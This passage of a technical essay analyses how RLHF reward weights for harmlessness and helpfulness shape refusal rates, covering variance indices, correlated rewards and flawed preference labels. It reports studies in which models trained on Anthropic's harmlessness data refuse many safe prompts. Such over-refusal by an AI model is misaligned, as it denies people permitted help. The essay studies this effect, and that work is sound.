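Reweighting is unreliable for a larger change in the weights. At $w_s = 3$ and $w_h = 1$ the model refuses 99.3% of the time, and at $w_s = 2$ and $w_h = 3$ it should answer 27% of the time, so each answer in the sample counts 55 times as much as a refusal. If the 100 responses include one answer, the estimated answer rate is 36% and the effective sample size is about 8, which is low enough to show clearly that the estimate is unreliable. If they include no answers, which happens about half the time, the estimate is 0% but the effective sample size is 100, the best possible value, because it does not reflect behaviours missing from the sample. An analyst should therefore also count how many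 times each behaviour of interest occurred and distrust any estimate based on only a few occurrences.

The method is most useful for small weight changes around a policy she has already trained. When beta is small, the changes must be much smaller still. At a beta of 0.001, changing a weight by 0.01 multiplies the relative count of two responses one point apart by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A policy trained with such a small beta has probably not reached the optimum either, so the exponent would be wrong as well as large. To test this, she can reweight one trained policy's responses to another's reward weights and compare the prediction with the second policy's actual responses. If the prediction moves in the right direction but too far, a larger beta in the exponent may fit better, though she would need a third policy to check the corrected value.

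### Training smaller models

Training 40 policies at one billion parameters takes far less compute than training them at seventy billion, but the resulting indices are useful for the larger model only if the reward weights have similar effects at both sizes. Nobody appears to have compared Sobol indices over reward weights between two model sizes.

The closest evidence is from Lu and Jiang's experiments, where accuracy fell in both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 models but rose in Qwen3-8B. This weakly supports using a small model from the same family rather than a convenient one from another family, but results varied too much between seeds for a few runs to settle the question.

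Some differences between model sizes are predictable. A small model may already refuse almost everything or almost nothing, so changing any weight would barely affect its refusal rate. Beta may also differ between sizes, as it did in Llama 2. Shortening the large model's training instead of using a small model has much the same effect as raising beta.

A developer can run the full design on the small model and then train the large one at perhaps six of the same settings. If the two models' outputs rise and fall together across those settings, the small model's ranking of the weights is a reasonable provisional answer. Its estimates of each weight's share of the variance carry over only if the relation between the outputs is linear. If a weight raises refusals in one model and lowers them in the other, the developer should discard the small model's results for that weight.

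### The training seed as an input

The simplest way to account for differences between seeds is to treat the seed as one more uncertain input. In the two-level example, the harmlessness and helpfulness weights contribute 1 and 0.25 to the variance of the log-odds. If seeds shift the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5, they contribute another 0.25. The shares of the total variance are then 0.67 for $w_s$, 0.17 for $w_h$ and 0.17 for the seed. Fixing the helpfulness weight would therefore reduce the variance by as much as removing the randomness of training.

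The seed also interacts with the weights when the output is a rate. The same shift of 0.5 in the log-odds moves the refusal rate by about 12 points when the rate is 62%, but only about 4 when it is 92%. A noise estimate from one setting of the weights may therefore be wrong at another.

Repeating some settings with new seeds is better than using the same seed for every run. Runs with different weights soon produce different responses, after which a shared seed no longer makes them comparable, and the results would describe only that seed anyway. If two runs at the same setting differ by $d$, then $d^2/2$ is an estimate of the seed variance, which the analyst averages over several pairs. The estimate is still rough. If the noise is normal and the estimated standard deviation is 0.5, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.3 to 1.4 with four pairs and from about 0.3 to 1.0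 with eight.

Evaluating on a finite set of prompts also adds noise, but using more prompts reduces it without additional training runs. If a model refuses 73% of the time, one response to each of 1,000 prompts estimates that rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

### Intervals and negative estimates

An index computed from a surrogate has error from both the finite number of predictions and the finite number of training runs used to fit the surrogate. Goda's algorithm computes an approximate confidence interval along with each Shapley effect, but when the algorithm is applied to a surrogate, the interval reflects only the first source of error. With enough predictions, the interval can therefore be extremely narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

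The analyst can measure the second error with a bootstrap. She draws as many settings as she trained, at random and with replacement, keeping repeated runs of a setting together. She then refits the surrogate and recomputes the indices, and repeats the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each index is its interval. If the surrogate is a Gaussian process, she can instead use the spread of the indices over random curves drawn from it, which avoids refitting on duplicated settings. Neither interval accounts for using the wrong kind of surrogate, such as a smooth curve fitted across a jump, so the held-out policies are still necessary.

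The pick-freeze formula often gives negative estimates of small first-order indices when applied to trained policies. A true index can't be negative, but the formula estimates it from a covariance, and that estimate can fall on either side of zero. If the true index is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.05, about a third of estimates will be negative. It is better to report these negative values with their intervals than to replace them with zero, which makes the average estimate too high. Subtracting the seed variance from a total index can also give a negative result because of estimation error.

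A surrogate's indices don't show this signal because they are true variance shares of a fitted function, and so are never negative. A weight that has no effect usually gets a small positive share from noise. The dummy-input check that Puy and colleagues use also works here if the analyst adds a column of random numbers to the data before fitting the surrogate.

### A plan for 40 runs and four weights

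Suppose a developer has four reward weights, has chosen independent ranges for them, and can afford 40 training runs.

1. Train 28 policies on a Latin hypercube design. This divides each weight's range into 28 slices of equal probability and uses each slice exactly once, so that no part of any range goes untested.
2. Train 8 more at settings already in the design, spread across the ranges, with new seeds.
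3. Train the last 4 at random settings and keep them out of the fit.
4. Measure every output of interest on all 40 policies, since extra outputs need no extra training.
5. Fit a Gaussian process with a noise term to the first 36, using log-odds for rates, and a polynomial of degree two for comparison. Check both on the 4 held-out policies and by leaving out one setting at a time.
6. If the checks are acceptable, refit on all 40 and compute Sobol indices, Shapley effects and intervals from the surrogate, with a dummy input for comparison.

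If the two surrogates rank the weights differently, she should report both rankings, because the runs have not decided between them.

A rough calculation gives the expected precision. Suppose the log-odds are additive, two of the four weights have no effect, and the other two account for 67% and 17% of the variance, with the seed accounting for another 17%. With 40 runs and a seed standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error on each weight's effect, measured per standard deviation of the weight, is about $0.5/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.08. The leading weight's estimated share would then usually fall between 59% and 73%, and the second weight's between 9% and 26%. A weight with no effect would usually get less than 2%. Real estimates would be less precise, because the surrogate also has to learn the shape of the response.

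Forty runs can identify a dominant weight, and can usually show that a weight contributes very little over the chosen ranges. They can't reliably order two weights with shares of 17% and 12%. They should be enough to detect an interaction that accounts for a fifth of the variance. An interaction that accounts for 3%, as in the running example, would be borderline detectable even for someone who knew which of the six pairs of weights to examine.

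The plan will probably miss rare failures. It covers only 32 different settings, and dividing each weight's range into thirds gives 81 combinations, so at least 49 contain no trained policy. If 1% of the settings produce a dangerous model, she has a roughly 72% chance of training none of them, and no surrogate fitted to the policies she did train would reveal them.

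## Correlated preference data and overlapping rewards

In the plan for 40 training runs, the developer's weights had independent ranges. This is a reasonable assumption when she sets each range by judgement. But when she estimates the weights from people's preferences, her errors are usually correlated because the rewards overlap. An analysis that ignores this correlation can rank the weights in the wrong order.

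### Correlated rewards and correlated weights

Two rewards are correlated if responses that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. This correlation depends on the reward models and the responses, so it exists even if the developer knows exactly what her weights should be. Two weights are correlated in the developer's uncertainty if learning the right value of one would change her best guess about the other, which can happen even if the rewards are uncorrelated.

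In the running example, the rewards are perfectly opposed, because refusing always gains harmlessness and loses helpfulness. The Sobol indices still worked as usual in most of the calculations, because the developer's uncertainty about one weight was independent of the uncertainty about the other. Only correlation between the weights prevents the variance from splitting into separate contributions.

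When the developer infers reward weights from data, correlated rewards lead to correlated weight estimates. Suppose labellers rate responses for overall quality, and she looks for the weights that best reproduce their ratings. If the two rewards nearly always agree, she can estimate their combined weight from the ratings but can learn little about how to divide it between them. Weights that are too high for one reward and too low for the other can fit the ratings almost as well as the correct weights, so the two errors tend to have opposite signs.

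For least squares, the size of the effect has an exact formula. Let the overall rating be $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let both rewards have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. With $n$ rated responses, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\rho \\ -\rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

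The correlation between the estimates is therefore $-\rho$, and each estimate has $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the variance it would have if the rewards were uncorrelated.

### Two rewards with a correlation of 0.85

If the rewards have a correlation of 0.85, their estimated weights have a correlation of −0.85, and each weight's standard error is 1.9 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated rewards. The table shows the effect on three outputs, with units scaled so that each estimated weight has a variance of 1.

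| Output | Variance if the weights were independent | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 2 | 0.3 |
| Difference of the weights | 2 | 3.7 |
| Log-odds of refusal, $2w_s - w_h$ | 5 | 8.4 |

Treating the weights as independent overstates the variance of their sum by a factor of 6.7, because it ignores that their errors mostly cancel when added. It also understates the variance of their difference, which is nearly twice the assumed value.

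In the last row, the log-odds of refusal equal half the sum of the weights plus one and a half times their difference, and the difference accounts for 99% of the variance. A developer can therefore estimate the sum very precisely from comparisons in which one response is better on both rewards, and still be unsure how the model will behave on a borderline request, where the rewards conflict.

This correlation also distorts the usual indices. For the sum of the weights, each first-order index is only 0.075. The formulas in an example from *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) attribute the remaining 0.85 to an interaction, although a sum has no interactions. The pick-freeze estimator breaks the correlation when it swaps columns, so it would give each weight a total index of 3.3 instead of 0.925.

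Something similar may have happened in an example from *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (Portone, White and Hart, 2025). They fitted a straight line plus a curved term to 100 measurements from a slightly curved function. The parameters of the line and the curve were independent before the fit, but afterwards the line's slope and a parameter setting the size of the curved term had a correlation of −0.94, because a steeper line with less curve fits the data about as well. The total index for the curve's parameters then came out above 1. Portone and colleagues note that this could not happen with independent groups, but a total index as they define it cannot exceed 1 for dependent inputs either, because the variance left after learning some of the inputs is never more, on average, than the variance at the start. The likelier cause seems to be their estimator,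 which swaps values between independent draws.

### Fitting to comparisons instead of ratings

Preference data usually consist of comparisons, so a developer would fit the weights with the Bradley-Terry model. The relevant quantities are then the reward gaps between the two responses in each comparison. (As with the slope formula, scores pooled across prompts can mislead.)

If most comparisons are close, the least-squares result holds almost exactly, and reward gaps with a correlation of 0.85 give weight estimates with a correlation of about −0.85. If many comparisons are lopsided, the correlation between the weight estimates is weaker. A comparison that labellers would decide the same way 99% of the time adds very little information to the fit, and the most lopsided comparisons are those where both rewards strongly favour the same response. These comparisons also contribute most to the correlation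 between the reward gaps.

For example, suppose both true weights are 1 and both gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Numerical integration of the Bradley-Terry likelihood then gives a large-sample correlation of about −0.67 between the estimates. Treating the estimates as independent would overstate the variance of their sum by a factor of about 3 instead of 6.7. More decisive labellers would weaken the correlation further. The least-squares figure is therefore a reasonable warning for a logistic fit, but the developer should use the covariance matrix from her own fit, which most statistical software reports.

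### When two rewards are identical

If two rewards always agree on a response's score $r$, their weighted sum is $(w_1 + w_2)\,r$, so only the total weight affects training. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0 define the same objective and the same best policy. The developer cannot use comparisons to choose between these splits, however many they collect.

A theorem on Bradley-Terry fits in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) excludes this case by assumption. It requires that no weighted combination of the internal features a network uses to compute its score have a gap of zero in every comparison. If rewards replace the features, two identical rewards violate this condition because their difference always has a gap of zero.

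When two rewards are identical, preference data determine only the sum of their weights, so any split between them comes from something other than the data. If the weights sum to 2, penalising their squares favours 1 and 1 over 2 and 0, because the squares add up to 2 instead of 4. Penalising absolute values doesn't distinguish between these splits, since both add up to 2. The symmetry axiom behind Shapley values gives equal shares to two identical rewards with equal weights. An analyst who assigns independent ranges to the two weights can compute Sobol indices, but the shares will reflect only the widths of those ranges.

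The same problem arises if one reward is a fixed multiple of another, as in the running example. On the borderline request, the harmlessness gap is always 2 and the helpfulness gap is always −1, so a developer can learn only $2w_s - w_h$ from comparisons. If this quantity is 1, she cannot tell weights of 1 and 1 from weights of 2 and 3. She needs a request with a different ratio of gaps, such as the benign question used earlier, where the log-odds of refusing are $w_s - 2w_h$. If she learns that this is −1, the only weights that fit both values are 1 and 1. Her weight estimates would still be correlated. If she measured both log-odds equally precisely, the correlation would be 0.8, positive this time because the rewards oppose each other on both requests.

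Real rewards are rarely identical, but nearly identical rewards make weights almost as hard to estimate. When two rewards have a correlation of 0.99, each estimated weight has about 50 times the variance it would have if the rewards were uncorrelated.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to merge overlapping rewards, for example by averaging helpfulness and correctness and giving the average one weight. This leaves fewer weights to study and removes the need to decide how to split weight between the two. However, training can no longer favour one over the other, which may matter on the few prompts where they disagree, such as a question whose honest answer is "I don't know".

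A developer who wants to keep both rewards can report a group index, which treats the overlapping weights as one input. The index is the share of the variance that learning the values of all these weights would remove. This is the value that Shapley effects give to a coalition.

*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) describes grouping as the straightforward solution for dependent inputs. The weights in a group may depend on one another in any way but must be independent of the weights outside it. The pick-freeze estimator works again if the analyst swaps all of a group's columns together, and with $g$ groups it needs $N(g+2)$ models instead of $N(k+2)$.

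For example, suppose the output is $w_1 + w_2 - w_3$. The first two weights each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of −0.85, and the third is independent with a variance of 0.3. The first two together account for half of the output's variance, and the third accounts for the other half. An analyst who assumed that all three were independent would attribute 43% of the variance to each of the first two and 13% to the third. She would rank the third weight last, although fixing it would remove more variance than fixing either of the others.

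A group index doesn't change if the analyst rewrites the weights inside the group, for instance as a sum and a difference. Portone and colleagues also prove that two descriptions of a group have similar indices if they have similar effects on the variance of the output. In *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013), a test with two inputs that were always equal gave results that corresponded directly to an ordinary analysis with the two merged into one.

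A group's index cannot show which of its weights matters. That is acceptable if a single survey would settle the whole group, but not if the developer can investigate only one of its weights. Grouping also fails if every reward overlaps with some other reward, because the only independent group may then contain all the weights, and its index is 1 whatever the policy does. Portone and colleagues argue that if two groups remain dependent, their total indices can still show which matters more, because a total index measures how badly one could predict the output without knowing that group's weights. They warn that this reasoning does not hold for three or more dependent groups.

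Analysts have also tried transforming the inputs to remove the dependence. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) mentions this approach among the alternatives. For rewards, it means subtracting from one reward the part that the other predicts. With a correlation of 0.85, the developer would replace $r_1$ with $r_1 - 0.85\,r_2$, and the estimated weights on the new pair would be uncorrelated. But each weight's share of the variance depends on which reward she adjusts. For the sum of the original weights, adjusting $r_1$ attributes 7.5% of the variance to the first new weight and 92.5% to the second. Adjusting $r_2$ instead reverses these figures, even though the data and the policy are the same.

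Collecting comparisons in which the rewards disagree is the only remedy that adds information. Suppose one response scores a standard deviation higher than the other on the first reward and a standard deviation lower on the second. By the least-squares formula, when the rewards have a correlation of 0.85, one such comparison gives as much information about the difference between the weights as 13 ordinary ones. Adding 75 of them to 1,000 ordinary comparisons would halve the variance of the estimated difference. In the logistic example above, one such comparison is worth more than 20 ordinary ones because the two responses are also almost equally likely to be preferred.

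If the gaps are normally distributed, the rewards disagree by this much in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 ordinary comparisons, so the developer would have to write the responses or prompt a model to produce them. These responses may be unlike anything the trained model would say, and labellers probably disagree with one another more often about them.

### What the labels measure in practice

Developers already fit weights to preference data with overlapping rewards. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model trained to predict ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. For each prompt, a small network outputs nonnegative weights that sum to one. Wang and colleagues fitted this network to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

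"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" reports that most of its 19 objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, so any weighted sum would have rewarded length. To prevent this, its method subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective. The combined score does well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but this does not show that the individual weights are accurate, because many different weightings of overlapping objectives can produce nearly the same total. A developer who saw a large weight on "correctness" and a small one on "helpfulness" could not conclude that people care more about correctness. Grouping the 19 objectives by their raw correlations would also help little, since most of them would fall into one group with verbosity.

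Helpfulness and harmlessness look like easier cases because people often describe them as opposites. Much of the public evidence about them comes from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audits. The dataset combines two collections. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, workers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful one, with no definition of harm and no instruction to consider anything else. The topics hardly overlap, since the helpful part covers subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part covers digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

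So no worker said which response was better overall when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. If a developer fitted the two weights to the pooled comparisons, the result would depend partly on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains, and it would not reflect how any person would trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

The audit also casts doubt on what the harmlessness labels reward. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 responses that workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had picked them because the alternative was worse. The auditors labelled each response only once,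 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a second reader would probably still find most of the responses unacceptable.

To see what models learn from these labels, they trained three older base models on the helpful part alone and on the full dataset, and tested them on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that look alike.

| Base model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
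|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the harmlessness comparisons made every model refuse many safe prompts too. Some of these "refusals" may be failures to understand, because the test looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset. A reward model fitted to such labels would score unhelpful responses as harmless. Raising its weight would then lower helpfulness both because the goals conflict and because the labels are flawed, and a sensitivity index cannot separate the two effects.

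### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the same dataset. They used three sizes of model from each of two families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained each on the helpful part, the harmless part or both, with three seeds each time. They counted how often each reward model scored the better response higher.

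| Test | Harmless only | Helpful only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, model should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, model should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |

The harmless and helpful models almost always disagree on refusals. A positive correlation on such prompts is therefore unlikely, although these accuracies do not measure correlation directly. The last row is more surprising because AlpacaEval tests ordinary helpfulness, and guessing would score 50%. The harmless models preferred the worse response about four times in five, as one would expect if nearly half of their training labels had rewarded a model for failing.

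Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, which is the mixed model's accuracy on the items that at least one single-objective model got right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, and they conclude that joint training loses much of what separate training learns. However, low retention can also mean that the mixed model is simply inaccurate on a hard test. When the two single-objective models disagree on nearly every item, one of them is nearly always right, so retention is close to the mixed model's overall accuracy. On the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, for example, retention is 0.864 and accuracy is 0.861. The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero than the single-objective models' scores, even when it ranked the responses correctly, so the same nominal weight would have less effect on a policy.

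The researchers then selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each objective's data. These sets overlapped by about 50% between the helpful and harmless models, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off those specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful and harmless models into the mixed one, the two sources mostly moved harmlessness results in opposite directions, and the effect on helpfulness results was close to zero.

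Reward models can share neurons without producing correlated rewards. The helpful and harmless models share about half of their most active neurons but score refusals in opposite ways, so an analyst should measure correlation on the scores. The overlap matters more if the developer trains one reward model on both kinds of data. Changing the data mix then changes how the model scores both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they are no longer two fixed rewards with separate weights. If the developer instead trains two reward models separately and freezes them, she can vary their weights as separate inputs, although the preference labels may not fully justify calling the rewards "helpfulness" and "harmlessness". All of these models were small, and larger ones may separate the objectives more.

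### Correlation before and after training

The correlation between two rewards also depends on which responses the analyst scores. Suppose the model in the running example can give an abusive reply as well as a refusal or an answer.

| Response | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | 1 |
| Abusive reply | −4 | −4 |

If the reference policy gives each of the three responses equally often, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.87, because both score the abusive reply low. After training with both weights and beta at 1, the closed-form policy gives the abusive reply about 3 times in 100,000, refuses 73% of the time, and answers otherwise. The correlation is then almost exactly −1, because the rewards rank refusing and answering in opposite order.

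Training tends to have this effect because it first removes the responses that score poorly on every reward, so the remaining choices are more often trade-offs. It can also weaken a reward's link with the others by reducing how much that reward varies. When Lu and Jiang trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the covariance between accuracy and the training signal shrank once accuracy stopped rising.

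A correction that removes correlation on one set of responses may fail on another. Wang and colleagues chose their verbosity adjustments so that the correlations were zero on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. A policy trained on the adjusted rewards will produce different responses, in which length and quality may be correlated again.

A developer who estimates reward weights from preference comparisons needs to know the correlation between the reward gaps in those comparisons, because it determines how the errors in her weights are correlated. To predict how the policy will respond to a change in the weights, she needs the covariance of the rewards on the policy's own responses, as in the slope formula.

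## Inconsistent preference data and uncertain reward models

Every calculation so far has assumed that refusing scores exactly 2 points higher than answering on harmlessness. In practice, a developer estimates this gap with a reward model fitted to labels, and different labels would produce a different gap. An analysis that varies only the weights ignores this uncertainty, so its results hold only for the gaps estimated from one set of labels.

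Those results can depend heavily on the harmlessness gap. When each weight is either 0.5 or 1.5, the harmlessness weight contributes 0.25 times the square of that gap to the variance of the log-odds of refusal, and the helpfulness weight contributes 0.25.

| Harmlessness gap | Share of $w_s$ | Share of $w_h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Labels can give a misleading reward gap because labellers make random mistakes, people persistently disagree, one person's answer changes with the wording of the question, or preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. Collecting more labels of the same kind fixes only part of the first problem and none of the others.

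### Random mistakes

If labellers judging harmlessness click the wrong button one time in ten, the refusal wins 80% of comparisons with the answer instead of 88%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2 to 1.42. The share of $w_s$ falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If labellers judging helpfulness make errors at the same rate, both gaps shrink and the share is 0.77, so most of the drop to 0.67 comes from one reward having noisier labels than the other. The Bradley-Terry model treats all labeller error as indecision, so careless clicks look like weak preferences.

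Mistakes and ordinary indecision also make the fitted gap vary from one sample of labels to the next. If a pair is compared $n$ times and one response wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. For a gap of 2, that is 0.31 with 100 comparisons and 0.03 with 10,000. This is only a rough guide, because a real reward model also learns from similar pairs. Collecting more labels reduces the sampling error but does not correct the shrinkage to 1.42.

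### People who go on disagreeing

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained each annotator's labels for two 2024 datasets whose public versions had only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

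The researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, and most of the disagreement did not look like carelessness. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Disagreement about whether to comply or refuse contributed to only 5% and 4%, so the overall disagreement rates are a poor measure of how much people disagree about borderline requests.

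The fitted scores don't reliably show which pairs annotators disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B and tested whether small score gaps identified the pairs with serious disagreement. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on their measure, where guessing would score 0.5. The way the developer combines the labels also changes the size of the gaps. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a model trained on majority votes gave the preferred response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for a model trained on every label. For a single pair, those probabilities correspond to gaps of 1.32 and 0.71, so switching to majority votes can have about the same effect as doubling the reward's weight.

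These results concern labels and reward models, not trained policies, but they also matter for the measured output if a language model measures it. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged (74%) as on pairs where they agreed (73%). Where annotators had split over complying or refusing, the judge favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

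Suppose half of the people in the running example have a harmlessness gap of 1 and the other half have a gap of 3. Together, they choose the refusal 84% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 1.67. No one in either group has this gap, and it is below the average of 2. The resulting share of $w_s$ is 0.74, while analysing the two groups separately would give 0.50 and 0.90.

The pooled gap is too low because a preference probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits the effect of people with very strong views. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves a general version for linear scores and normally distributed differences between responses. The fit is then proportional to an average of people's preferences weighted by the variance of each person's choices, so the most decisive people count least. In the paper's two-group example, 70% of people score an option 1 point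 above the alternative and 30% score it 10 points below. The average is −2.3, but the fitted score is +0.05, which has the wrong sign. For a harmlessness reward, the people who count least may be those who see a serious danger that others overlook.

### Answers that change with the wording

The last calculation depends on each person having a stable view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels reflect no settled preference. They compared pairs of ratings that the same annotator had given to very similar material on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by their participants, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 were.

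The PluriHarms count overstates the problem, because it includes pairs of prompts where one really was more harmful than the other. The 281 observations on prompts that meant the same thing in different words are better evidence. Of these, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical terms. These observations come from only three pairs of prompts, so the percentage could be quite different for other pairs.

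PRISM also contains exact repeats. One annotator rated the same reply to the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent repeats and attributed 57% of them to people having no real preference about the content. But they used the content to decide the category, which partly guarantees their finding that all inconsistencies on trivial content were of this type. All these data are also ratings, and a person who rates more harshly on one day than another might still put two responses in the same order, which is all that a comparison records.

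In PluriHarms, inconsistency apparently did not cancel out across annotators, which makes it matter more. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 cannot be very inconsistent. Either way, the developer's rule for excluding annotators changes what counts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and they did not train any policies.

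Unstable wording affects the indices as if each person disagreed with themselves. If a request produces a gap of 1 in one phrasing and 3 in another, a policy with both weights at 1 refuses it 50% or 88% of the time depending on the phrasing. A developer who used only one phrasing to collect labels and measure refusals would get precise shares but no sign that the other phrasing gives different ones.

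### Weights hidden inside a reward

A harmlessness label also combines several considerations. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) studied which of them prevail when they conflict. GPT-4o judged which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs in the test data from two safety datasets, and the researchers used those conflicts to infer how the human labels implicitly rank the principles. So a single harmlessness reward contains its own set of weights, which the annotators set without anyone writing them down.

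The labels did not always follow the principles, even when the principles did not conflict. On the harmless part of Anthropic's dataset, the labels contradicted the unanimous principles 28.9% of the time. GPT-4o's judgements will account for some of this mismatch, but it fits with the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who found many unacceptable responses among those that workers had marked as less harmful.

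Buyl and colleagues then compared the human ranking of principles with the rankings implied by models' judgements, measuring the share of pairs of principles that were ordered differently. On the same dataset, reward models fine-tuned on the labels differed from the human ranking on 14% and 21% of pairs. Two language models trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%. These larger differences do not establish a severe loss between reward model and policy, because the researchers asked the trained models to judge pairs of responses and did not examine the responses they write. The model with the 71% figure was probably a poor judge. When the principles unanimously favoured one response, it chose the other two times in three, which is worse than guessing, and its score was much the same before preference training. The experiment shows that a reward model can copy the annotators'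 hidden weights fairly closely, but not how closely a policy follows them.

### Preferences that run in circles

Suppose labellers compare a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer for harmlessness. They prefer the refusal to the partial answer, the partial answer to the full answer, and the full answer to the refusal, each 73% of the time. To match these rates, the Bradley-Terry model would have to score the preferred response 1 point higher in each pair, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero.

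Raheja and Pochhi explain that people can produce such a circle if different qualities decide different comparisons. A circle can also arise when everyone's preferences are consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses refusal > partial > full, partial > full > refusal, and full > refusal > partial, then two thirds of people prefer the refusal to the partial response, two thirds prefer the partial response to the full one, and two thirds prefer the full response to the refusal.

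A fit to circular preferences still returns scores, but they depend on which pairs the developer sampled. If labellers never compare the full answer with the refusal directly, the differences from the other two pairs add up, and the refusal scores 2 points above the full answer, as in the running example. Yet most people asked directly would choose the full answer. The table shows how the fitted gap changes as direct comparisons become more common, with the other two pairs compared equally often.

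| Direct comparisons per comparison of each other pair | Fitted gap, refusal minus full answer | Predicted preference for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.37 | 41% |

The true figure is 27% in every row. A developer with no direct comparisons would conclude that $w_s$ is the dominant weight, while one with equal numbers of each kind of comparison would conclude that it has no effect on the choice between refusing and fully answering. A mixed population can cause a milder form of the same problem even when no preferences form a circle, because the fit that Aouad and colleagues describe matches choice frequencies only on average over the sampled pairs.

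To check for a circle, a developer can have labellers compare all three pairs from a set of three responses, convert each preference rate into log-odds, and add them up around the circle. The total should be zero under the Bradley-Terry model and is 3 in the example. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the total has a standard error of about 0.4, so a circle this strong would be obvious. It is much less clear how often strong circles occur in harmlessness or helpfulness labels, so testing for them seems wiser than assuming them.

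### When a few labels matter

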